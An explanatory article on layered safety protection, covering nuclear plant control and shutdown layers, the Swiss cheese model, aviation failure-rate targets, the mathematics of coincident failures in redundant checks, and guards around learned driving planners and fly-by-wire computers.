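# Defence in depth for safety-critical automation: independent checks in aircraft and in self-driving cars

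## What layered protection is and what a driving planner does

Defence in depth protects a dangerous operation with several safeguards, one behind another, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. Nuclear engineers formalized the idea most fully, and aviation, railways and hospitals use it too. Developers of self-driving cars have adopted it more recently, partly because the cars depend on software whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

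### Terms

A *layer* is one of several safeguards, meant to stop a hazard that the others let through. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the collision-avoidance unit on board adds another layer by issuing a climb or descend command when another aircraft comes too close.

*Redundancy* means having more than one component able to do the same job. An airliner has a generator on each engine, and either can power the essential systems. This protects well against a part wearing out, but not against a cause that affects every copy. If the fuel runs out, both engines stop, and so do both generators. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The usual remedy is *diversity*, making redundant components differ in design, data or method so that they fail in different situations. Many airliners, for example, carry a ram air turbine, a small propeller that drops into the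 airstream and generates electricity without fuel.

*Independence* is harder to achieve than diversity. Two layers are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Designers use diverse components in the hope of making failures independent, but an aircraft with airspeed probes from two manufacturers still lacks independence if the same ice blocks both designs. Software has the same problem, and it is well documented. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide for developers of autonomous vehicles, report that diverse programs improve reliability, but usually by much less than they would if they failed independently. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because the hard parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

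A *monitor* compares behaviour with what the designers expect and reports any disagreement. A light that comes on when the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings differ is a monitor, and the pilots still have to work out which reading is wrong. A *guard* is a monitor that can also block or replace an action. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is controlled by machine learning and is safe as long as it stays inside a "geofence", a fixed portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position and triggers an override if it strays, and a conventional guidance system then steers. The guidance system is the *fallback*, the simpler behaviour or system that takes over when a guard intervenes.

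A *cross-check* verifies another person's or channel's work against separate information. On an airliner the *pilot flying* controls the flight path and the *pilot monitoring* checks it, and the two swap roles between flights. When the pilot flying dials a new altitude into the autopilot, the pilot monitoring compares it with the clearance that came over the radio. (If the pilot monitoring only reads the dial aloud, nobody has cross-checked anything.)

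### Control, limitation and shutdown in a nuclear plant

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set out the nuclear version in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). They divide protection into five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and limiting systems catch abnormal operation when it happens anyway.
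3. Engineered safety features handle the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management deals with worse ones.
5. Emergency services outside the plant reduce the harm from any release of radioactive material.

The advisers call the independence of the levels a key element. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is based on the same five levels.

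This scheme includes a series of three automatic systems, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a pattern for protecting machines that use AI. The control system runs the plant efficiently from minute to minute. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, the limitation system brings it back without stopping power production. If the plant still crosses a safety limit, the shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers build all three with care, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee the safety target.

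The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for a large pressurised-water reactor, shows the purpose of the middle layer. Feedwater pumps supply the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. If one main pump stops and a standby pump is available, the control system starts it within a few seconds and normal operation continues. If there is no standby, a limitation function drops a selected group of control rods into the core (a "partial trip") and lowers the generator's output to a level that two pumps can support. Otherwise the water in the steam generators could fall far enough to set off a protective action. Other limitation functions work in stages. As the fuel's margin against overheating shrinks, they block any increase in power, then reduce power, then order a partial trip to avoid a full one.

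The safety report describes these functions under the heading "Control Systems Not Required for Safety", with the stated purpose of minimising the need for protective actions and keeping the plant available. An emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, and completing one can require both automation and expert operators. The middle layer also helps safety indirectly by reducing the number of demands on the shutdown system. Each demand carries some chance of failure, which engineers call the *probability of failure on demand*. If that probability is one in 10,000 and the limitation system cuts demands from ten a year to one, the expected rate of failed shutdowns drops from one in 1,000 years to one in 10,000 years, provided the remaining demands are no harder to meet than the ones it removed.

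More than one reactor uses this idea. Koclas's *Reactor Setback Program* describes a routine that monitors ten parameters, including feedwater level and steam generator pressure, and automatically lowers reactor power when they reach set values.

Protection layers that appear separate on a diagram can still share a weakness. In the British version of the EPR nuclear reactor, the limitation system and the main protection system run on the same make of computer platform, according to EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012). A flaw in that platform could disable both, so the design adds further protection on a different platform, and a non-computerised system in case every computerised function fails.

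### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, written for doctors, Reason (2000) compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

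Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the picture to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later contributed the comparison to cheese. Reason distinguished two kinds of hole. *Active failures* are the slips and mistakes of people at the controls. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that earlier decisions about training, maintenance or equipment left in the system, and they can go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. The distinction moved attention away from blaming the last person to touch the controls, which is a large part of why the model spread through aviation and medicine.

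The Swiss cheese model's weakness is that it relies on chance to explain how holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, with an accident happening when they align. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in the alignment. Real holes have causes, and one cause can open several of them. The IAEA advisers warn that a fire or an earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that during the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were not diverse.

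Treating failures as random makes extra layers look more effective than they are. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by arguing that his critics focused on the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignored his earlier ones, including a 1993 version with an arrow directly from management decisions to the state of the barriers. Reason also said that he never intended the cheese as a scientific model. These points defend Reason fairly, but they are a weaker defence of the picture most people remember. When Perneger showed the drawing without its text to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it, only about half read the arrow as a path towards an accident.

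The layers that protect an ordinary airline flight start years before take-off. Designers have to ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Factory inspectors check the aircraft during assembly, and mechanics later examine and replace parts on a schedule. Regulators license the pilots, who regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, and duty-time rules keep exhausted crews from flying. Before departure, dispatchers plan around the weather and add reserve fuel. In the cockpit, two pilots work through checklists and check each other. On many aircraft types, flight computers block commands that would cause a stall, and alarms sound if the aircraft gets too close to the ground. Air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away. A line of thunderstorms can weaken several of these layers at once by overloading the controllers, using up the reserve fuel and tiring the crew.

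### How a self-driving car works

A self-driving car runs through the same chain of steps many times a second. The chain starts with the *sensors*. Cameras take images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. *Perception* software, today largely neural networks, turns this raw data into objects such as a van, a cyclist or a kerb. Together these make up the *world model*, the car's current picture of the road layout, the signs and signals, and the other road users with their likely intentions. A *planner* uses the world model to work out a path and a speed, and the *controls* convert these into steering, acceleration and braking.

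Bloomfield and Rushby call the current picture the "local model" and pair it with a "domain model" of how things behave, such as how fast a car can brake, how tyres grip and how long people take to react. If the local model places a cyclist ten metres ahead, the car can use the domain model to predict where she will be in three seconds. Engineers can write the domain model by hand, or a network can learn it.

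An error in one stage of the chain carries through to the stages after it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", alternated between the two, and then switched to bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her. A better planner would have had little useful information, since the world model contained no person steadily crossing the car's path.

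A *learned driving planner* is a trained neural network that proposes the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Its input is typically the world model in numerical form: the current and recent positions of each nearby road user, the shape of the lanes, the state of the traffic lights, the car's own motion and the route to the destination. Some designs have no explicit world model and feed camera images directly into the network. The output is a trajectory, a series of points that each have a time attached. For a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, a six-second trajectory with a point every half second has twelve points spread over about 80 metres. The car drives only the first part of the trajectory before the planner produces a new one.

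Older planners follow rules that engineers write, such as slowing down if the gap to the car in front falls below two seconds. An engineer who dislikes the resulting behaviour can find the rule, see why it applied and change it. But rules that are reasonable individually can contradict each other or leave cases uncovered, as they could in the "expert systems" of the 1980s. Traffic keeps producing cases that the rules don't cover, which is much of the reason for using planners that learn instead.

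To train a planner, engineers commonly give the network many recorded traffic situations, along with what a human driver did in each. A training program repeatedly compares the network's trajectory with the human's and slightly adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the difference. Some teams add practice in simulation, with a score for safe progress. Nobody writes a rule for keeping a two-second gap, so if the finished planner keeps a sensible distance, that behaviour is spread across the weights. Developers hope that a network that does well on its training examples will also do well on similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby stress that no strong method exists to guarantee this. Developers can narrow the problem by restricting the car to an *operating domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to drive.

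Reviewers of conventional safety-critical software check whether the specification meets the safety requirements, whether the code implements the specification, and whether any code that traces back to no requirement could do harm. To do this, they must be able to explain why each piece of the program is there. A reviewer of a learned planner can read the code that runs the network, which is mostly multiplication and addition, but the driving behaviour depends on the network's weights. There may be millions or billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a requirement such as "give way to pedestrians". Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this still falls some way short of the understanding a safety case needs. The same problem makes repairs awkward. An engineer can edit one rule without changing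 the others, whereas retraining can improve a network's average performance but, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn, introduce new faults in situations it used to handle.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to place little trust in the network and to put guards around it. This is fairly easy for the geofenced aircraft, because ordinary navigation equipment can determine whether it is inside its airspace. A car's guard needs to locate pedestrians, which normally requires perception software that is itself built with machine learning. If the guard and the planner share one world model, neither can respond to a pedestrian who is missing from it.

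## Setting a failure target and counting what a second check adds

Before designers can decide how many layers of protection a machine needs, they have to decide how often it may fail. Civil aviation has the most detailed answer. The United States and Europe both certify airliner systems under rule 25.1309, which requires engineers to grade each *failure condition* by severity. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of every altitude display in the cockpit. The more severe its effect, the rarer it has to be.

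### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its current guidance on the rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), attaches a number to each grade:

| Severity | Typical effect | Official term for the permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 |
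| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 1 in a billion |

The limits apply to each failure condition separately. A condition limited to one in a billion per flight hour should never occur in the whole service life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Component failure rates are seldom known precisely, so the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for the two rarest grades.

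The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed Concorde's systems one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total meant adding up the risk from every hazard on the aircraft, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because the safety record has been acceptable. But the figure of 100 was a convenient guess, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions could meet every individual limit and still exceed the intended total.

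A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a manufacturer calculates that a critical bolt will break once in a hundred billion hours, the FAA still tells it to assume that the bolt breaks and to show that the aircraft survives. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would rule out as unrealistic, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for the exception.

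Several failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so if two instruments take their airspeed from the same probe, losing both is a single failure. The FAA lists other common causes to look for, including leaking fluid, a local fire, a lost power supply and mistakes in the requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same ban on single failures in *CS-25 Amendment 24*. Manufacturers can still miss a single failure. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with.

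The FAA does not think anyone can yet put useful probabilities on crew errors. Instead, analysts may treat the crew's response to a warning as successful if the crew can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. This all-or-nothing method is crude because pilots respond correctly most of the time, but not always.

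### Why nobody can test for it

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system about which nothing is known except that it has run for some number of hours without failing. The best available prediction, they say, is that it has about a 50% chance of running for the same number of hours again without failing. This follows from treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible at the start. At a failure rate of *r* per hour, the chance of surviving *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). Integrated over all rates, the value for 2*n* hours is exactly half the value for *n* hours.

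Even this weak assurance about the next billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need more than a century. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three times as long, and a single failure during the test would require still more testing.

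Testing can demonstrate much weaker targets, though doing so is still hard. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers have to draw cases at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, reproduce those conditions faithfully, and reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that can be scientifically justified for software "relatively modest".

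Engineers combine testing with calculation to show that an airliner is safe enough to certify. They measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure, and calculate how often dangerous combinations should occur. If each of two parts fails on one flight in 30,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight about once in a billion flights. This method does not work for design mistakes, because a faulty line of software does not wear out at a steady rate. The FAA instead relies on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing, reviewing and checking requirements and designs. The worse the possible effect of a mistake, the stricter the process has to be.

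Evidence from that process also lets engineers conclude more from the same amount of testing. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults can treat *n* hours without failure as good evidence for the next 10*n*. They can also build confidence in stages. A new aircraft type may need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few are flying, and 10,000 hours of testing can supply that. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, and points out that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the point about early users but argue that their risk is still tolerable if the initial confidence is justified.

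This method does not suit a learned driving planner well. The 95% has to come from examining the design, and nobody can trace a planner's weights back to its requirements. The method also assumes the future will resemble the past, so a developer who retrains the planner every few weeks has to explain why hours driven by earlier versions still count as evidence.

### A target for the road

Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over ten deaths per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a car takes about 33 million hours to cover a billion miles, so the target is about 3 deaths per 100 million hours (3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour).

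This is 30 times aviation's one in a billion, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The aviation figure covers one failure condition out of perhaps a hundred, while the road figure covers every way the car might kill someone. If a car's designers divided their allowance among 100 failure conditions, each would get 3 in 10 billion per hour, a tighter limit than an airliner's. On the other hand, a catastrophic failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, while most fatal car crashes kill one or two.

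The public may also want more than a tenfold improvement. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, said that ten to one was "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible. A hundredfold improvement would mean roughly 3 deaths per billion hours, and a thousandfold improvement roughly 3 per 10 billion.

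Testing can come closer to verifying the road target than the aviation one. A thousand cars driving without a break would cover a billion miles in just under four years, which is long but conceivable if the software stays the same throughout. Testing for a target 100 times better than human drivers would take the same fleet nearly 40 years. For the stricter targets, developers have to calculate the failure rate of the whole system from the rates of its parts, including the checks, as aircraft engineers do.

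### Multiplying two layers

For any layer of protection, the accident rate is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the probability that the layer fails on demand. For example, the FAA accepts a figure of about 3.5 fires in aircraft cargo compartments per 100 million flight hours. If an uncontrolled fire would destroy the aircraft, the suppression system has to work at least 97 times in 100 to bring the accident rate below one per billion flight hours. The multiplication is valid only if the fire does not also disable the suppression system, such as by burning through its wiring.

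The rate of dangerous events can be hard to estimate. The FAA lists both 1 in 100 and 4 in a million as the chance that a flight will need its stall warning.

If two independent checks each miss one dangerous event in 10,000, multiplying the probabilities shows that both will miss the same event one time in 100 million. Real pairs of checks can easily miss more than this, even if they share no parts and never communicate.

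Two pedestrian detectors might never fail in the 99% of situations where the pedestrian is easy to see. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because the person is wearing dark clothes on a wet, unlit road, and there each detector misses one person in 100. Each still misses 1 in 10,000 overall (1% of 1%), so testing the detectors one at a time would give the same results as before. But in the hard situations, both miss the person 1 time in 10,000. Since 1% of situations are hard, the joint failure rate is one in a million, a hundred times worse than for independent checks.

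The more the failures are concentrated, the less the second check is worth. Each row below describes two checks that individually fail once in 10,000 demands:

| Share of situations that are hard | How often each check fails in them | How often both fail, over all situations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
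| 0.01% | every time | 1 in 10,000 |

In the bottom row the second check adds nothing at all.

These differences can decide whether a car meets its target. Suppose a planner proposes a potentially fatal path once every 100 hours, and the car follows it only if two checks both miss it. If 1% of situations are hard, the result is one death in 100 million hours, which is within the target of 3 in 100 million. If only 0.1% are hard, the result is one death in 10 million hours, more than three times the target. Developers could not tell which case they were in by testing each check separately, so they also need ways to measure how often both checks fail together in the car.

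### The formula behind the example

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, worked out the general case for computer programs. They imagined all the programs that competent teams might write for a job. For each situation *x*, they defined a difficulty, θ(*x*), as the chance that a program picked at random from this collection fails in *x*. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail in that situation is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all situations gives:

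P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the risk someone would calculate by assuming independence. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. In all other cases, the risk with separate teams is higher under this model than it would be if their failures were independent. In the pedestrian example, the squared average is 1 in 100 million and the variance is 99 in 100 million, so the variance accounts for 99% of the total risk of one in a million.

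Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs that teams might produce. A particular pair could do better or worse than average, and a developer can't tell from the formula which is true of theirs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, asked what happens when the teams deliberately work in different ways, with different algorithms or sensors for instance. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes:

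P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The mathematical case for diversity is that a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If a camera performs poorly in the dark and a radar performs poorly near metal bridges, and dark roads and metal bridges coincide only by chance, the covariance is zero and multiplying the two failure probabilities gives the right answer. If the camera's hard situations are easy for the radar and vice versa, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independence would predict.

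The formula also shows that, even without a negative covariance, a pair that mixes two methods never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs (A with A and B with B), because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. One of the unmixed pairs can still be the best of the three if its method is much more reliable. Developers who rely on a negative covariance need to demonstrate it, since even sensors as different as cameras and lidar both perform worse in heavy rain.

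### The beta factor

Engineers rarely know the difficulty of every situation, so in industry they often use a cruder number. The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced the *beta factor* in the 1970s. It is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and therefore take out its partner as well. If each of two components fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

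With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and β at 5%, common causes contribute 5 in a million and coincidences about 1 in 100 million, so the coincidences are negligible. In the simplest version of the model, a common cause disables every copy at once, so a third identical component would leave the total at about 5 in a million. The money for a third copy would be better spent on reducing β.

The international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, includes a scoring sheet for estimating β. Engineers earn points for measures such as keeping cables apart, using different technologies and having different people maintain each channel. The resulting values run from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Even the lowest value for a sensor, 1%, gives the same one-in-a-million figure as the pedestrian example.

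The beta factor's weakness is that its value comes largely from judgement. The IEC's version covers random hardware failures, and nobody has a comparable scoring sheet, backed by decades of failure records, for two neural networks trained on overlapping data.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*N-version programming*, an idea that owed much to Algirdas Avižienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, means running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their answers. In the mid-1980s many engineers hoped that such versions would fail almost independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

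Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simplified missile-defence program, which read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

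Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 130 expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with a test statistic of about 100, where 2.33 was enough to reject it with 99% confidence.

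By their counts, a single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures about 54-fold, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if the failures had been independent. When one program failed, its partner also failed about 2% of the time, which is like a beta factor of 2%. A majority vote among three programs, an arrangement related to those in some flight computers, cut failures about 19-fold on average.

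Some of the coincident failures came from different students making the same mistake, and others from different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, often where the geometry was awkward. The year before, Eckhardt and Lee had described a similar pattern, in which some inputs were harder than others.

Avižienis and his colleagues disputed the experiment, arguing that Knight and Leveson had not followed the full discipline of N-version programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to represent real systems. On this view, better testing would have removed many of the faults that coincided. Lyu and Avižienis later ran an automatic-landing project under a stricter process and reported that the programs shared very few faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had meant to test only whether failures were statistically independent, and that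 experiments at UCLA had used students too.

The objection about testing has some merit, since students' programs with failure rates near 1 in 1,000 are far less reliable than flight software. But a larger NASA-sponsored experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues published in 1991, partly answered it. Sixty programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of an aerospace program, which then went through independent validation. The versions' failures still coincided more often than would be expected by chance.

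None of this shows how strongly failures would coincide in software reliable enough for an airliner. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why experiments are unlikely to show this. At such low failure rates, observing enough failures to check for independence would take as long as testing the reliability directly. They also find the arguments for assuming independence too weak. An engineer who multiplies two very small software failure rates is therefore relying on independence that nobody has measured.

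### A guard that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply probabilities for two channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, deals with a complicated main system and a guard simple enough that it might have no design faults. For the guard, they use the probability that it has a fault rather than how often it fails.

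The argument is short. If the guard has no fault, the two cannot fail together. If it does have one, assume the worst, namely that it fails on every occasion when the main system fails. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(guard has a fault)

The main system's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the guard has a fault, because whether the guard has one is settled before any demand arrives. Dark roads and awkward geometry can make two programs fail together, but they cannot put a fault into a guard that has none. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and reviewers are justifiably 99% sure that the guard is free of faults, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. If they are justifiably 99.9% sure, the pair fails at most once in ten million.

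This gives designers a strong reason to keep guards small. A team can hope to prove that a few hundred lines of code meet their specification, and can justify claiming a high probability that the code has no faults. For a program of a million lines, or a large neural network, the chance of a fault is close to 100% and the bound becomes useless. The method works well for a geofence around an unmanned aircraft, but not for a pedestrian detector, which can't realistically be expected to detect everyone in all conditions.

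The two probabilities are estimates, and the same doubt can affect both. If the people who wrote the requirements misunderstood the hazard, the main system and the guard may both be wrong on the same demands, and a proof that the guard meets its specification will not help. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term for the chance that such a shared misunderstanding makes both useless. If assessors put that chance at 1 in 100,000, it is ten times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the two probabilities.

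Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements, but investigators have traced failures to faulty or missing requirements. Further work to prove the guard's code correct can therefore stop improving overall safety if nobody has put similar effort into asking whether the guard checks for the right thing.

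The bound also covers only the guard's failures to act. A guard that intervenes when nothing is wrong can itself cause an accident, for example by braking hard in front of a lorry, so designers have to count that risk separately.

### Faults between inspections

All these calculations assume that the guard is switched on and working when it is needed. A guard that rarely has to act can break without anyone noticing. Aviation engineers call a failure *latent* if no warning or indication reveals it when it happens.

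Suppose a guard's hardware breaks once in 100,000 hours on average, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. Just before an inspection, the chance that it is already broken is about 1 in 100. The average chance over the interval is half that, or 1 in 200. If the design would otherwise fail once in 10,000 demands, hidden faults make the guard about 50 times less reliable than its designers think. An automatic self-test after every ten hours of use would cut the average chance of a hidden fault to about 1 in 20,000 without changing the hardware.

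Until recently American rules could let such faults through. In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the agency acknowledged that its regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a hidden failure, combined with one more, could cause a catastrophe. A new version of 25.1309 took effect in September 2024, more than four years after EASA adopted similar limits. Where two failures would be catastrophic together and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show three things:

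1. Adding further protection is impractical.
2. With the hidden failure already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
3. The combined probability of the hidden failures that could pair with any one active failure is no more than 1 in 1,000.

These limits apply in addition to the one-in-a-billion limit, so a design can meet that overall figure and still fail to comply. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails visibly once in ten million hours. Its backup fails invisibly four times in a million hours and is inspected every 1,000 hours. Over a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of losing both is one in a billion. The FAA still counts the design as non-compliant, because the chance of a hidden failure can reach 4 in 1,000. The overall figure is an average, so it doesn't show that a small group of aircraft are flying with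 no backup, one failure away from a catastrophe.

The FAA also ranks the remedies. Manufacturers should first try to eliminate hidden failures, for example with a monitor that alerts the crew when the backup has broken. If that is impractical, they should shorten the time a failure can stay hidden, preferably with system checks at power-up or pilot checks before the first flight of the day. Scheduled maintenance at long intervals is the least preferred remedy.

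The timing of inspections can also make layers fail together. Suppose two guards each have a 1 in 100 chance of being broken by the end of their inspection interval. Each is broken 1 time in 200 on average, so both would be broken 1 time in 40,000 if their failures were independent. If mechanics inspect both on the same day, both are broken 1 time in 30,000, because both guards are least reliable just before the next inspection. Time since inspection plays the same part here as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If the mechanics inspect one guard halfway through the other's interval, the figure improves to 1 in 48,000 with the same number of inspections. Staggering the work also makes a tired mechanic less likely to repeat the same mistake on both guards in one shift. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far from any airport similarly avoid having one person work on both engines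 during the same visit.

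## Building flight computers that check one another

A *fly-by-wire* airliner has computers between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. When the pilot moves the stick, the computers receive an electrical signal and work out how far each surface should move. Hydraulic actuators then move the surfaces. If a computer stops, a spare can take over. A computer that keeps running but sends wrong commands is harder to deal with, because something has to detect the error quickly. A fault that drives the *elevators*, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, to their limits can overstress the airframe within seconds.

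Airbus and Boeing both run several computers at once and compare the results. Airbus compares them in pairs, and Boeing compares them in threes.

### Pairs in the Airbus A320

The A320, which entered service in 1988, has five flight control computers, any one of which can keep the aircraft flying safely. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, explain that each computer checks itself using two units with separate processors, memories, power supplies and software. The command unit drives the actuators, while the monitoring unit calculates what the command unit should be doing.

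Suppose the pilot pulls back gently and the elevators should move 3 degrees, but a fault makes the command unit ask for 12:

1. The monitoring unit calculates 3 degrees, so the two results differ by 9, which is more than the permitted threshold.
2. The difference lasts longer than a set confirmation time, which rules out a momentary glitch.
3. Relays cut the whole box off from the actuators.
4. The box's "healthy" signal disappears, and the computer next in order of priority takes over with little or no jerk.

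The box cannot identify which of its two halves is wrong, but this doesn't matter because both go out of service together. The monitoring unit also compares its own calculation with the elevator's actual position, so it can detect a faulty actuator as well as a faulty calculation.

Two of the five computers are ELACs (elevator and aileron computers), which Thomson-CSF built around a Motorola processor. The other three are SECs (spoiler and elevator computers), which other companies built around an Intel processor. Within each type, the command and monitoring units run different software, so the aircraft carries four different programs. This is meant to prevent a single bug from driving a surface to its limit, and the use of two types of computer is meant to prevent a single bug from shutting down all five. One type contains the sophisticated control laws, which use measurements of the aircraft's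 motion, while the other contains only *direct* laws, which move each surface in proportion to the stick.

Airbus also separates the equipment physically. The computers are in three places, and their wires take separate routes under the floor, overhead and through the cargo compartment, so debris from a burst engine is unlikely to cut them all. Any one of the three hydraulic circuits is enough to control the aircraft. If every computer fails, the pilots can still move the rudder and the adjustable tailplane through mechanical links.

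To catch latent failures in the monitoring units, each computer tests itself when the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day.

### Threes in the Boeing 777

The 777 has three primary flight computers, called channels, and each channel contains three processors, called lanes. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, describes how a command passes through them:

1. Four simpler units, the *actuator control electronics*, measure the positions of the pilot's controls and broadcast them over three separate data buses.
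2. All nine lanes calculate how far each surface should move.
3. Within each channel, one lane acts as master and transmits the result. The other two compare it with their own results and can declare the master failed.
4. Each channel compares its command with those of the other two channels, selects the middle value and sends it on.
5. The actuator control electronics convert the command into an analogue signal that moves the surface.

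If one lane fails, its channel keeps working, and if a whole channel fails, the other two channels keep working. Because of this redundancy, an airline may keep flying passengers for ten days with two lanes out, provided they are in different channels, or for one day with a whole channel out.

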